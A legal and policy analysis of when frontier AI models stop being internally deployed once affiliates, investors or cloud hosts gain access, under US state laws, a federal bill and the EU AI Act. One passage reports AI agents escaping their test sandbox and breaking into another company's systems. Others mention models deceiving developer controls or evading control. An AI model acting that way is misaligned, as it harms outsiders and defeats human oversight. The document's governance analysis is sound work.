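# Where internal deployment ends: affiliate, investor and cloud-partner access to frontier AI models

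## What internal deployment means and why the company's boundary matters

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence model inside the organisation that developed it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, use a new model for their own work before they offer it to customers, for example to write code, run experiments or check the company's security. Some models are never sold. Much of the law on frontier models, and many of the developers' own safety rules, depend on whether a model has left the company. This is easy to determine for a single firm with its own staff and computers. It is harder when the developer belongs to a corporate group, has licensed its models to a large investor, or keeps them on another firm's servers, because people outside the developer may then be able to use a model that has not been released to the public.

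For example, the American developer Anthropic made an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, about six weeks before announcing the model on April 7, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic also used a copy without the usual safeguards in a virology trial, which compared people who had that copy's help with people who had an older model or no model. In April the company gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It said it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The model was then no longer purely internal, but it was still unreleased, in that neither the public nor ordinary customers could have it.

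The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since become shorter, but their only evidence for GPT-5 is that one outside evaluator had three weeks with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superhuman system. It may never release any of the models it builds before then.

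### Entity, group, licensee and host

Meta is legally a collection of entities, each of which can own property, sign contracts, employ people and owe duties in its own name, although people usually speak of it as one company. Entities under common control form a corporate group, typically a parent and the subsidiaries it owns. Two subsidiaries of one parent are sister companies, and any member of a group is an affiliate of the others. Affiliates may share a brand, a building and a chief executive and still be separate persons under a contract or a statute. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta deployed only internally, for Instagram and Facebook. A lawyer applying a statute that places duties on a "person" might have to ask which Meta entity employed the engineers who used the tool.

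A licensee has contractual permission to use something that another party owns. The licence can be narrow (one purpose, one year, no copying) or so broad that the licensee can do nearly everything the owner can. Buying shares in a developer does not by itself make an investor a licensee, although one deal may include both shares and a licence. A host is a firm whose data centres store and run the model on the developer's behalf.

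These firms also differ in what they hold. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training, and anyone with a usable copy can run it. Ownership is the power to decide who else may have the model. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights. A right of use is permission to run the model or obtain answers from it. A host has custody but may have no right to use the model. A customer usually has a right of use without custody, and receives the model's answers but not its weights. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes closed models as accessible only through controlled interfaces. A licensee may have both custody and a right of use without owning anything. A thief has only custody but can still run the model.

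RUSI also distinguishes the model from the system, which is the application that contains the model along with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The distinction matters for any transfer between firms because a firm that receives the weights can build its own system around them, with its own filters or none. If it connects through the developer's interface instead, it works inside the developer's system, and the developer can log its requests and cut it off.

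### What the published definitions include

Since 2025, researchers and companies have published several definitions of internal deployment that look interchangeable. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same wording, but with "within" the organisation. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) defines internal models as those available only to company employees and perhaps to "a few external experts" to whom the company gives access. Meta's safety rules of April 2026, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, use the phrase "exclusively available to Meta personnel". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) refers to use "within the provider itself", where "provider" is the EU's term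 for the person who develops a model and brings it to market or puts it into service.

None of these wordings mentions affiliates. Stix and colleagues drew on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a survey by 96 experts, which divides deployment into use by the developer and release to the public or to private customers. A sister company fits neither category well, because it is not the developer and is hardly a customer if it pays nothing.

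Read closely, the definitions give these answers to the question whether a model stays internal once it reaches another firm:

| Definition | Sister company | Investor with a licence | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Unclear | No | Yes, if the host cannot open or run the model |
| Kwon and Casper | Unclear | No | Probably, if the host does not use the model |
| Acharya and Delaney | Probably not | No, a few experts aside | Yes, if the host cannot open or run the model |
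| Meta | Probably, for firms that Meta controls | No | Yes, if the host's staff cannot reach the model |
| Pistillo | No, if the provider is one legal entity | No | Yes, if the host does not use the model |

The definitions differ most in how they treat a sister company. "Organization" has no fixed legal meaning. Two subsidiaries with mixed teams, one management and one set of security rules could reasonably count as a single organisation, while a subsidiary with its own board and servers looks like a separate one. "Employees" suggests people who have an employment contract with one particular entity, unless "company" means the whole group. "Meta personnel" probably includes a sister company's staff, since people ordinarily use "Meta" for the group. However, Meta does not define "personnel" in its list of terms, so it is uncertain whether the term covers even contractors.

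The investor fails every test because of words like "exclusively" and "only". But the same researchers do include some outsiders. Stix and colleagues' list of who might have privileged access before release includes contractors, government partners, and outside participants in early-access programmes for artists and testers. The developer admits these people for limited purposes, mostly testing. An investor, by contrast, gives the model to its own engineers for use in its own products, and it would be a stretch to call several thousand engineers "a few external experts".

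Meta has a separate category, "limited deployment", for releasing a final version to a limited set of trustworthy external parties. An unfinished version shared with a partner doesn't clearly fit any of Meta's categories. The category also affects what Meta discloses. Meta promises a public report on risks and safeguards when it releases a model widely in its products or publishes the weights. For internal use, it promises to give the relevant authorities a summary of its risk assessments "as appropriate". For a limited deployment to another firm, it promises the public report only if it considers one appropriate.

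Whether a model stored on a host's servers counts as internally deployed depends on whether the definition covers access or only use. If access alone is enough to make a deployment external, as "access and/or usage" suggests, then a model is externally deployed whenever the host's administrators could copy its weights, even if they never do. If only use counts, as in Pistillo's wording, storing the model with a host does not make its deployment external. Pistillo also writes of use within the provider's "walls", but a literal reading would make every model in a rented data centre external, which can hardly be the intention.

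Delaney and colleagues instead define "internal use" by the model rather than the user. Their term covers unreleased models, as well as in-house versions of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public versions. This definition identifies the versions that cause concern but doesn't help decide who counts as inside the company.

### Why the line matters

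The company's boundary affects a developer's legal duties. California, New York and Illinois require a public report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to a "third party", and the EU's rules depend on whether someone has placed a model on the market or put it into service. Delaney and colleagues note that California and New York also require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them periodically. But Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have borrowed an assumption from product law, that danger begins when a product reaches the market, and that it fits frontier models badly.

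Models used inside a company can differ from those it sells in their safeguards, permissions and stability. A model on sale has normally been trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage restrictions. Customers reach it through an interface that meters and logs what they do. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy would get, such as reading the company's private code, starting training runs or calling on other AI systems. Staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. Because no customer depends on a stable version, developers can change it continuously, so an assessment may describe a rather different system from the one in use a month later.

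Outsiders see little of how a company uses its models internally. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Internal use gets no such scrutiny, and regulators learn only what the company chooses or is required to tell them. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects everything that comes after it, because developers use today's internal models to help build the next ones.

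Kwon and Casper rely largely on executives' public statements and earlier research, and Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, called their own account of internal safeguards speculative. Company documents have since confirmed parts of this picture; for example, Anthropic has used a helpful-only Mythos Preview.

A more serious incident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) escaped their isolated environment during the company's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Because OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure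 what the models could do, the incident is weak evidence about routine office use, but strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders without having been released to them.

Developers accept weaker safeguards for internal use because, as Kwon and Casper put it, the company controls the environment and the users are employees instead of anonymous strangers. Both reasons weaken when the model goes to another firm, which hires its own people and may run its own machines. Delaney and colleagues identify two main sources of danger from internal models, which are misbehaviour by the model itself and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with it. Each additional firm that holds the weights increases the number of people who could do this. If one of them steals a copy, the developer's safeguards no longer apply to that copy.

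There is still a case for a wider boundary. A sister company's staff are also identifiable, and a common parent can impose the same security rules on all its subsidiaries. The developer may know a colleague elsewhere in the group better than a contractor in its own office. If every transfer between entities counted as external, a reorganisation on paper could create new duties while the same people kept using the same model in the same building. But if transfers within a group never counted as external, a developer newly acquired by a large company could give the buyer's entire workforce access to its unreleased models and still call the deployment internal.

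An unreleased model can reach another firm by three routes. The first is group membership, where a parent or sister company gets the model because one owner controls both firms. The second is a licence or investment, where the recipient is independent, or claims to be, and gets access through a contract. The third is hosting, where a cloud company holds the weights so that the developer can use them. One firm can be investor, licensee and host to the same developer, and in that case holding the weights does not settle whether it may run the model for its own purposes.

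## The third-party test in California, New York and Illinois

Three state laws require a public report when a new frontier model goes to a "third party," but none defines that term. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first and has applied since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026.

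The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT), which has followed all three laws, describes them in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) as a single regulatory template with local additions. Their definitions match almost word for word. One caution is that the New York wording on "deploy" and "person" comes from the Assembly's bill, A. 9449, but Hochul signed the Senate's, S. 8828, which DWT summarises in matching terms.

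### The trainer owes the duties

The duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person who trained a frontier model or began to train it. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on another firm's model is not a frontier developer, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. So a sister company, investor or cloud host does not become a frontier developer by receiving an unreleased model, and the laws apply to its use of the model only through the developer's duties.

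A modest amount of further training probably doesn't change this. Suppose a sister company receives a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is still a frontier model, because the original training counts towards the total. But in California and New York a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the sister company has used less than 1 per cent of the total. Illinois's shorter definition covers a developer that trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold, and most likely leads to the same answer.

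Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, though the definitions do not say what counts as control. A laboratory with $40 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a group with billions in revenue. The definitions use "affiliate" only to set this revenue threshold. In California's codified text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the word appears only in its own definition and once in the threshold.

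In New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to publish a required document apply only to large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A small developer that does not publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the main penalty clause does not cover small developers.

An affiliate that runs a frontier model in New York or Illinois probably has no duty of its own to file a disclosure statement. Both states require large frontier developers to file one before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for a missing statement, $1,000 a day, applies to "any person" who does these things without a filing, which would include a sister company that runs the model in Manhattan. However, the penalty clause refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only of large frontier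 developers. By operating the model in Manhattan, the sister company can still bring it under New York's act, which applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

### What deployment triggers

Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of recipients and requires neither payment nor public access, so a confidential transfer to one business partner is enough. For instance, Anthropic's supply of Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners would count as deployment unless the main purpose was to test or improve the model.

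Under an exception in all three laws, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Illinois adds "researching". The exception lets developers send a model to outside testers before they have published anything. It also covers a sister company that runs safety tests or lends engineers and computers to finish the training, so it doesn't matter whether those affiliates are third parties.

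The exception covers only work on the model that the developer hands over. A sister laboratory that uses the model to write code for a different model is not developing the one it received. Illinois's extra word does little to widen the exception, since the model must still be the subject of the research, not just a tool for it. The exception is harder to apply when access serves more than one purpose. An advertising team that runs its campaigns on an unreleased model and sends back comments is helping to evaluate it, but few people would call evaluation the primary purpose. The definition also doesn't specify whether the developer's or the recipient's purpose counts.

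A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's contact details and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

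Developers can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that many already publish alongside a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. They probably could not use redactions to conceal that the model exists.

### What internal use triggers

The rules on internal use apply only to large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Illinois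 has postponed the framework requirement until January 1, 2028, but not the transparency report.

Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York leave "extensively" undefined. The word, which also appears in the Illinois act, could refer to how long people use the model, how many people use it, or how much the company relies on its output. The vagueness matters if affiliates count as internal users. Giving a model to a parent company with tens of thousands of staff looks extensive by any measure, but a trial by one team at a sister company may not qualify.

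Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. New York requires the office's agreement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) interprets the Illinois law as requiring the agency's agreement too. All three states exempt these documents from public-records requests. Kwon and Casper add that under the California and New York laws, regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them.

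The July draft of California's bill would have required large developers to post their assessments of internal-use risk on their own websites, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Later amendments removed that duty and made summaries of the assessments confidential, according to a subsequent bill analysis by the California Legislature. Whether an affiliate's use counts as deployment or internal use therefore matters much more under the enacted version, because only deployment leads to a public report. Under the July draft, the risk assessments would have become public either way.

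### Whether an affiliate is a third party

In ordinary legal usage, a third party is someone outside a given relationship. A sister company is a third party if the insider is the developer alone, but not if the insider is the whole corporate group.

Most of the textual evidence favours the narrower reading of internal use, which treats affiliates as third parties. Under each law the developer is a "person", and an affiliate is by definition another person with a certain connection to the developer. The legislatures already had the term "affiliate" when they wrote these definitions and could have limited deployment to third parties "other than an affiliate", but they did not.

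In California, that silence is weaker evidence than it seems. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July 2025, the definition of "deploy" already had its present structure, with the same reference to a third party and the same exception. The bill did not yet define "affiliate". It defined a large developer by the computing threshold alone, and the committee proposed adding a revenue test, then set at $100 million. So "affiliate" probably entered the bill with the revenue test, after the drafters had settled the definition of "deploy", and they may never have considered the two words together. New York and Illinois then copied the result.

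The drafters' other uses of "third party" suggest that the term can include affiliates. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the memorandum that Hochul issued when she signed the original act. Under the memorandum, a developer reporting an incident that involves a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" may explain that its knowledge is limited. The word "unaffiliated" would be redundant if a third party could never be an affiliate. California's July 2025 draft would have made developers disclose the early access they gave to third-party assessors, "whether or not the third party was independent". In its audit rules, the Illinois General Assembly forbids a large developer to hire a third party if either has a financial interest in the other. That rule excludes parents and subsidiaries, which would be unnecessary if "third party"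 already excluded them.

The three passages support the same reading, but not conclusively. Hochul's memorandum was about incident reports, and her phrase does not appear in the amended act's sections on definitions, transparency and incident reporting. California dropped the remark about independence before the bill passed. The Illinois rule would still have an effect if affiliates were not third parties, because it also covers minority investors, and lawyers often add a redundant word for safety.

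Treating affiliates as third parties also prevents a gap in the reporting duty, because the developer then owes a transparency report when it first transfers a model to an affiliate. If affiliates were not third parties, a developer could give a finished model to a sister company, which could then sell it to the public. On a literal reading, nobody would owe a report, because the developer would have given the model to no third party and the sister company, having trained nothing, would not be a frontier developer. A court would probably avoid that result by holding that the developer makes the model available to customers through its sister company, but it would not need to do so if affiliates counted as third parties.

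The best argument for counting affiliates as part of the developer is the definition of "person". In the New York Legislature's version, the word covers companies, partnerships and similar bodies, and also any "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase Illinois also uses. If several companies in a corporate group trained a model together, with one supplying the researchers and another the computers and data, the "person who trained the model" could be all of them. Each company would then be part of the developer, and giving it the model would not be deployment.

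This argument depends on what the companies did, not on who owns them. A sister company that took no part in the training has not acted in concert with anyone to train the model, but two unrelated companies that built a model jointly might together be one developer. Common ownership alone cannot make a group a single person, because the revenue threshold would then not need to add in the affiliates' income. New York's ownership disclosure also refers to the developer's "ultimate parent" as distinct from the developer.

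The argument is weaker in California because SB 53's chapter on frontier models neither defines "person" nor mentions acting in concert. The meaning of "person" therefore has to come from the state's general law. A group that relied on the language about acting in concert in New York and Illinois could not assume that it was also a single developer in California.

### Three readings and what each requires

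The texts can be read to treat an affiliate's use of the model as deployment by the developer, as part of the developer's own internal use, or as neither. The table shows what a large developer would have to do when it gives an affiliate an unreleased model for ordinary business use, once all the duties are in force.

| Duty of a large developer | Affiliate use is deployment | Affiliate use is internal use | Affiliate use is neither |
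|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report | Yes, by the time of the transfer | No | No |
| Review of risks and safeguards before the transfer | Yes, as its framework describes | Yes, if the use is extensive | No |
| Confidential summaries to the state | Not for the affiliate's use | Yes, for any assessment that covers the affiliate's use | Not for the affiliate's use |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

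The middle column is nearly empty for a small developer, which does not have to write a framework or send summaries. If an affiliate's use were treated as internal, only the duty to report incidents and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would remain. There cannot be many such cases, because affiliates' revenue counts toward a developer's size, which makes most developers in wealthy groups large.

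If affiliate use is deployment, a developer must disclose publicly that an unreleased model exists when it gives the model to a sister company for its products. It must also disclose what the model is for and, if the developer is large, what catastrophic risks it found. Companies would object, with some justification, that a change in corporate structure alone could then create a duty to publish. But the developer would have to publish only one report for each new model or substantial modification, however many affiliates receive it, and a group could avoid the duty by training and using the model within one entity.

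The case for treating affiliate use as internal rests partly on the wording of the summaries. They cover risk from "internal use of its frontier models", where "its" identifies the developer's models but not the people using them. The clause on protecting weights mentions "internal or external parties", so the drafters evidently thought a party could be internal. This interpretation would also give regulators some information, which may be why it appeals as a compromise. But "internal" would have to mean internal to the group, while every other duty attaches to the developer as a separate person. The developer would also have to assess work done by people it doesn't employ, possibly on computers it cannot inspect.

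The remaining possibility is that affiliate use is neither deployment nor internal use. On a literal reading, a sister company is too close to the developer to be a third party, yet its staff are not the developer's staff, so their use is not internal either. One objection is that the framework provision refers to the decision to deploy a model or to use it extensively internally, which suggests that the legislatures thought these were the only possibilities. But the exception for testing already allows something in between, since an outside evaluator's access is not deployment and can hardly be called the developer's internal use. The legislatures evidently accepted this gap for people examining the model, but it is much less likely that they meant to allow one for a whole company doing its daily work.

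If the gap exists, a developer must still report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. This offers little protection. If a thief copied the weights from the sister company's servers, the theft would be reportable only if it led to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Other reportable events are a loss of control that injures or kills someone and a model's use of deception against its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The developer might not notice this deception in a copy that another company is running.

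The sister company's employees would also be in a weak position. Illinois forbids a "frontier developer" from retaliating against staff who report dangers, but the sister company is not a frontier developer, so its employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

On the wording alone, the strongest reading in all three states is that affiliate use is deployment. In New York and Illinois, however, if the affiliate helped train the model, the group may be one developer and the use internal. Treating affiliate use as neither deployment nor internal use makes the least sense as policy, but it is the least burdensome reading for a developer to adopt.

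### Why released models are mostly unaffected

The dispute matters in practice only for unreleased or substantially modified models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys something new. Once it has published the report and put the model on general sale, it can give the same version to every company in its group without publishing another, whether or not those companies are third parties. The internal-use rules still apply to released models, but the developer's own staff will normally be using those models too.

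Whether a sister company is a third party matters again when a developer modifies a model it has already released. A developer might release a model with its usual safeguards and then give a sister company a "helpful-only" copy. It must produce a new report if the copy is a substantially modified version and the sister company is a third party. None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require disclosure, so each one sets its own test. A test based on capability gains could exclude the removal of safeguards.

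Continuous updates make the test even harder to apply. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. By March it may be considerably more capable, although no single change was big enough to count. A sister company connected to the developer's latest internal version would receive each change as it happened. Even if every transfer to an affiliate qualified as deployment, the developer could argue that it had deployed nothing new since the first report.

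Legislators could have avoided much of this by counting the developer's own use as deployment. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly did so by defining "deploy" as using a foundation model or making it foreseeably available to third parties. That wording would cover both use within the developer and use by a sister company that counts as a third party. SB 315 uses California's narrower definition.

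### Who can settle the meaning

New York is best placed to resolve the uncertainty without new legislation. Its Department of Financial Services can make any rules it needs to carry out the act, and could use that power to state whether affiliates are third parties. California's responsible agency has no comparably broad power, as DWT notes, so a binding answer there would have to come from a court or the legislature.

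A court case on this question could take a long time to arise. California leaves enforcement of the civil penalty to its Attorney General. New York and Illinois also let their attorneys general seek penalties, and they rule out private lawsuits under the acts. A competitor or a worried citizen therefore has little chance of getting a court to decide the question. An attorney general would first have to learn that the transfer had taken place, and the dispute is over whether the developer must file the report that would reveal it. A developer that regards affiliate use as internal might mention it in a confidential summary, but one that regards it as neither internal use nor third-party access would have no duty to mention it.

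Federal law could also make the question moot. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards the New York and California laws as prime targets.

### The federal bill's custody test

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", according to Kwon and Casper. The phrase "third party" doesn't appear in the definition they quote. If a developer copies its weights onto servers that only a sister company controls, the model has left the developer's custody, and common ownership doesn't obviously matter.

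The custody test is less clear when a sister company's staff send requests to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. "Providing access outside the custody of the developer" must include access by people outside the developer, even though the model itself arguably never leaves the developer's custody. Ordinary customers of commercial AI services use models in the same way, and a definition of deployment that excluded them would miss most of the industry. Whether the sister company's staff are outside the developer depends on who counts as the developer, so the bill has the same problem with shared access as the state laws.

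The bill would also require every covered developer to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not it had deployed anything. Only the ban on deployment without compliance depends on custody. Treating an affiliate as internal can exempt a model from public reporting under the state laws, but it would not exempt the model from the federal programme. Kwon and Casper doubt that the programme would achieve much for models that never leave the developer, because officials cannot request material from a company they do not know to be covered, and the bill's enforcement depends on a release. The same weakness would affect a model shared within a group. Officials would have to know about the model before they could ask to see it, and the ban would not apply if the group persuaded them that the model was still in the developer's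 custody.

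## The market and own-use tests in the EU AI Act

Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends on whether someone has placed a model on the EU market or put a system containing it into service, whereas the American state laws depend on whether a third party has received the model. A company can put a system into service by using it itself, so a model kept in-house can still fall under the Act. But no article explicitly addresses internal deployment, and the argument that the Act covers it relies on several definitions and one disputed recital.

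### Why Article 2 treats models and systems differently

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for the AI systems that contain models. Article 3 supplies the definitions, slightly condensed here:

| Term | Article | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 3(3) | A person or body that develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, paid or free |
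| Deployer | 3(4) | A person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity |
| Placing on the market | 3(9) | Making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time |
| Making available on the market | 3(10) | Supplying a system or general-purpose model, paid or free, for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity |
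| Putting into service | 3(11) | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to the deployer for first use or for own use in the Union |

In the EU AI Act, the terms "deployer" and "putting into service" apply only to AI systems, not to models. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place the models on the market. If a laboratory in Paris gives its engineers a coding assistant that contains an unreleased model, it has put the assistant into service for its own use and is both the assistant's provider and its deployer. On an ordinary reading, however, the laboratory has not placed the model on the market.

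The model's status matters more than the assistant's because the Act's rules on severe risks from powerful AI apply to models. The most demanding rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and border control, which don't include an ordinary coding assistant. The starting date for these uses has moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, so the presumption covers every frontier model.

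A developer could also argue that its unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, because the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Recital 97 and its exception

Recital 97, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles, closes much of this gap. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and then markets that system or puts it into service. In the Paris example, the laboratory builds the assistant on a model it trained, and puts the system into service by opening the assistant to its staff. Under the recital, this also places the model on the market, so the laboratory owes a model provider's duties even though nobody outside the company has used the model.

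The recital also exempts providers from the obligations for models if they use their own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential" to supplying third parties with a product or service, and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. A tool that summarises meeting notes might qualify, but one that screens job applicants would not, because it affects the applicants' rights.

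Coding is a harder case. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. If a company relies that heavily on a model to maintain the products it sells, the process looks essential. A company that used the model only to design its successor could argue that current customers would get the same service without it.

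The exception may not be available for frontier models at all. The next sentence of Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of their potential for serious harm. On a natural reading, even harmless office work with such a model would not qualify for the exception. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are those that follow market placement, so the sentence does not settle how the Act treats a model that has never been placed on the market. That answer is weak once the developer has built the model into a system and put the system into service, because the model then counts as placed on the market.

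The main legal weakness is that this point appears only in a recital, Recital 97. Pistillo cites the EU Court of Justice's 1989 judgment in *Casa Fleischhandels* for the principle that a recital may help to interpret a rule, but under the same judgment a recital cannot be a rule. Pistillo applies a similar limit when he rejects a broad research exemption based on Recital 109 because it would depart from the Act's articles. A developer could use that reasoning against Recital 97 and argue that the legislature deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule on models. The best reply is that the Act leaves "supply" undefined, so the recital interprets an open term instead of contradicting a clear one. That reply seems the better argument, though a court could disagree.

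### The Commission's examples

The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has adopted a similar interpretation. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Most describe ordinary distribution, such as offering the model through a programming interface or a cloud service, or copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. The last is a company's use of a model for internal processes that are "essential" to a product or service it provides to others or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this.

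The last example is the reverse of Recital 97's exception, so under it, internal use outside the exception counts as placing the model on the market. The example also does not mention integrating the model into a system. Pistillo quotes it as covering models "used for internal processes" and leaves out the conditions, which makes the example sound broader than it is. However, the example also omits the recital's sentence on systemic risk, so it may understate how far the Act covers frontier models. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

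A developer's duties before it places a model on the market are less clear. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and that all later development by or for the provider concerns the same model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can be before training ends. But one passage on notification refers to providers training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, so a company with no such plan could argue that it has nothing to notify. *EU Commission* (2025), a note on the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Commission's AI Office was supposed to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation.

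### Pistillo's case for coverage

Pistillo argues that the Act already covers most internal deployment, though he accepts that the question is open. He offers four ways it could cover an internal system. A developer that makes the system available to staff in the EU puts it into service for its own use. The developer may also be placing it on the market, since the definition requires only supply in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. When the staff use the system, the developer becomes a deployer located in the Union. Even if the system runs abroad, the Act applies under Article 2(1)(c) when someone uses its output in the Union, for example when a research agent in California produces results for colleagues in Munich.

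Not all of these routes bring the model under the Act. Under Recital 97, a model counts as marketed only when its provider markets the system or puts it into service, and putting it into service for own use must happen "in the Union". If the agent runs in California and only its findings reach Munich, the Act may cover the system but not the model. A developer might therefore avoid the systemic-risk duties by giving its EU staff the results but no direct access. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

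He makes two arguments about models. The more ambitious is that supplying a model for use in the provider's own business already counts as placing it on the market. He draws on the EU's deforestation regulation, which treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But he concedes that this reading would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and that it may not fit the natural meaning of the words.

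Pistillo prefers the argument from Recital 97 because developers rarely use a bare model. To write and run code for a company, a model needs an interface, access to computers and permission to act, and adding these makes it part of a system. Integration therefore usually comes before public release, and few useful internal models would remain outside the Act. The argument is convincing about how companies work, but it relies on the recital and so has the same legal weakness.

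Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems that contain them, it would cover specialised, less capable internal systems but omit the most powerful ones. The legislature may still have accepted some imbalance. Pistillo quotes another legal commentary that calls the obligations on model providers a "light" version of those for systems.

### The research exceptions

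Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically" developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exception for a model it uses only to design better models. Pistillo argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exception narrow, because the provider must build the model for scientific research and use it for nothing else. A model that also writes product code or helps the legal department would not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service.

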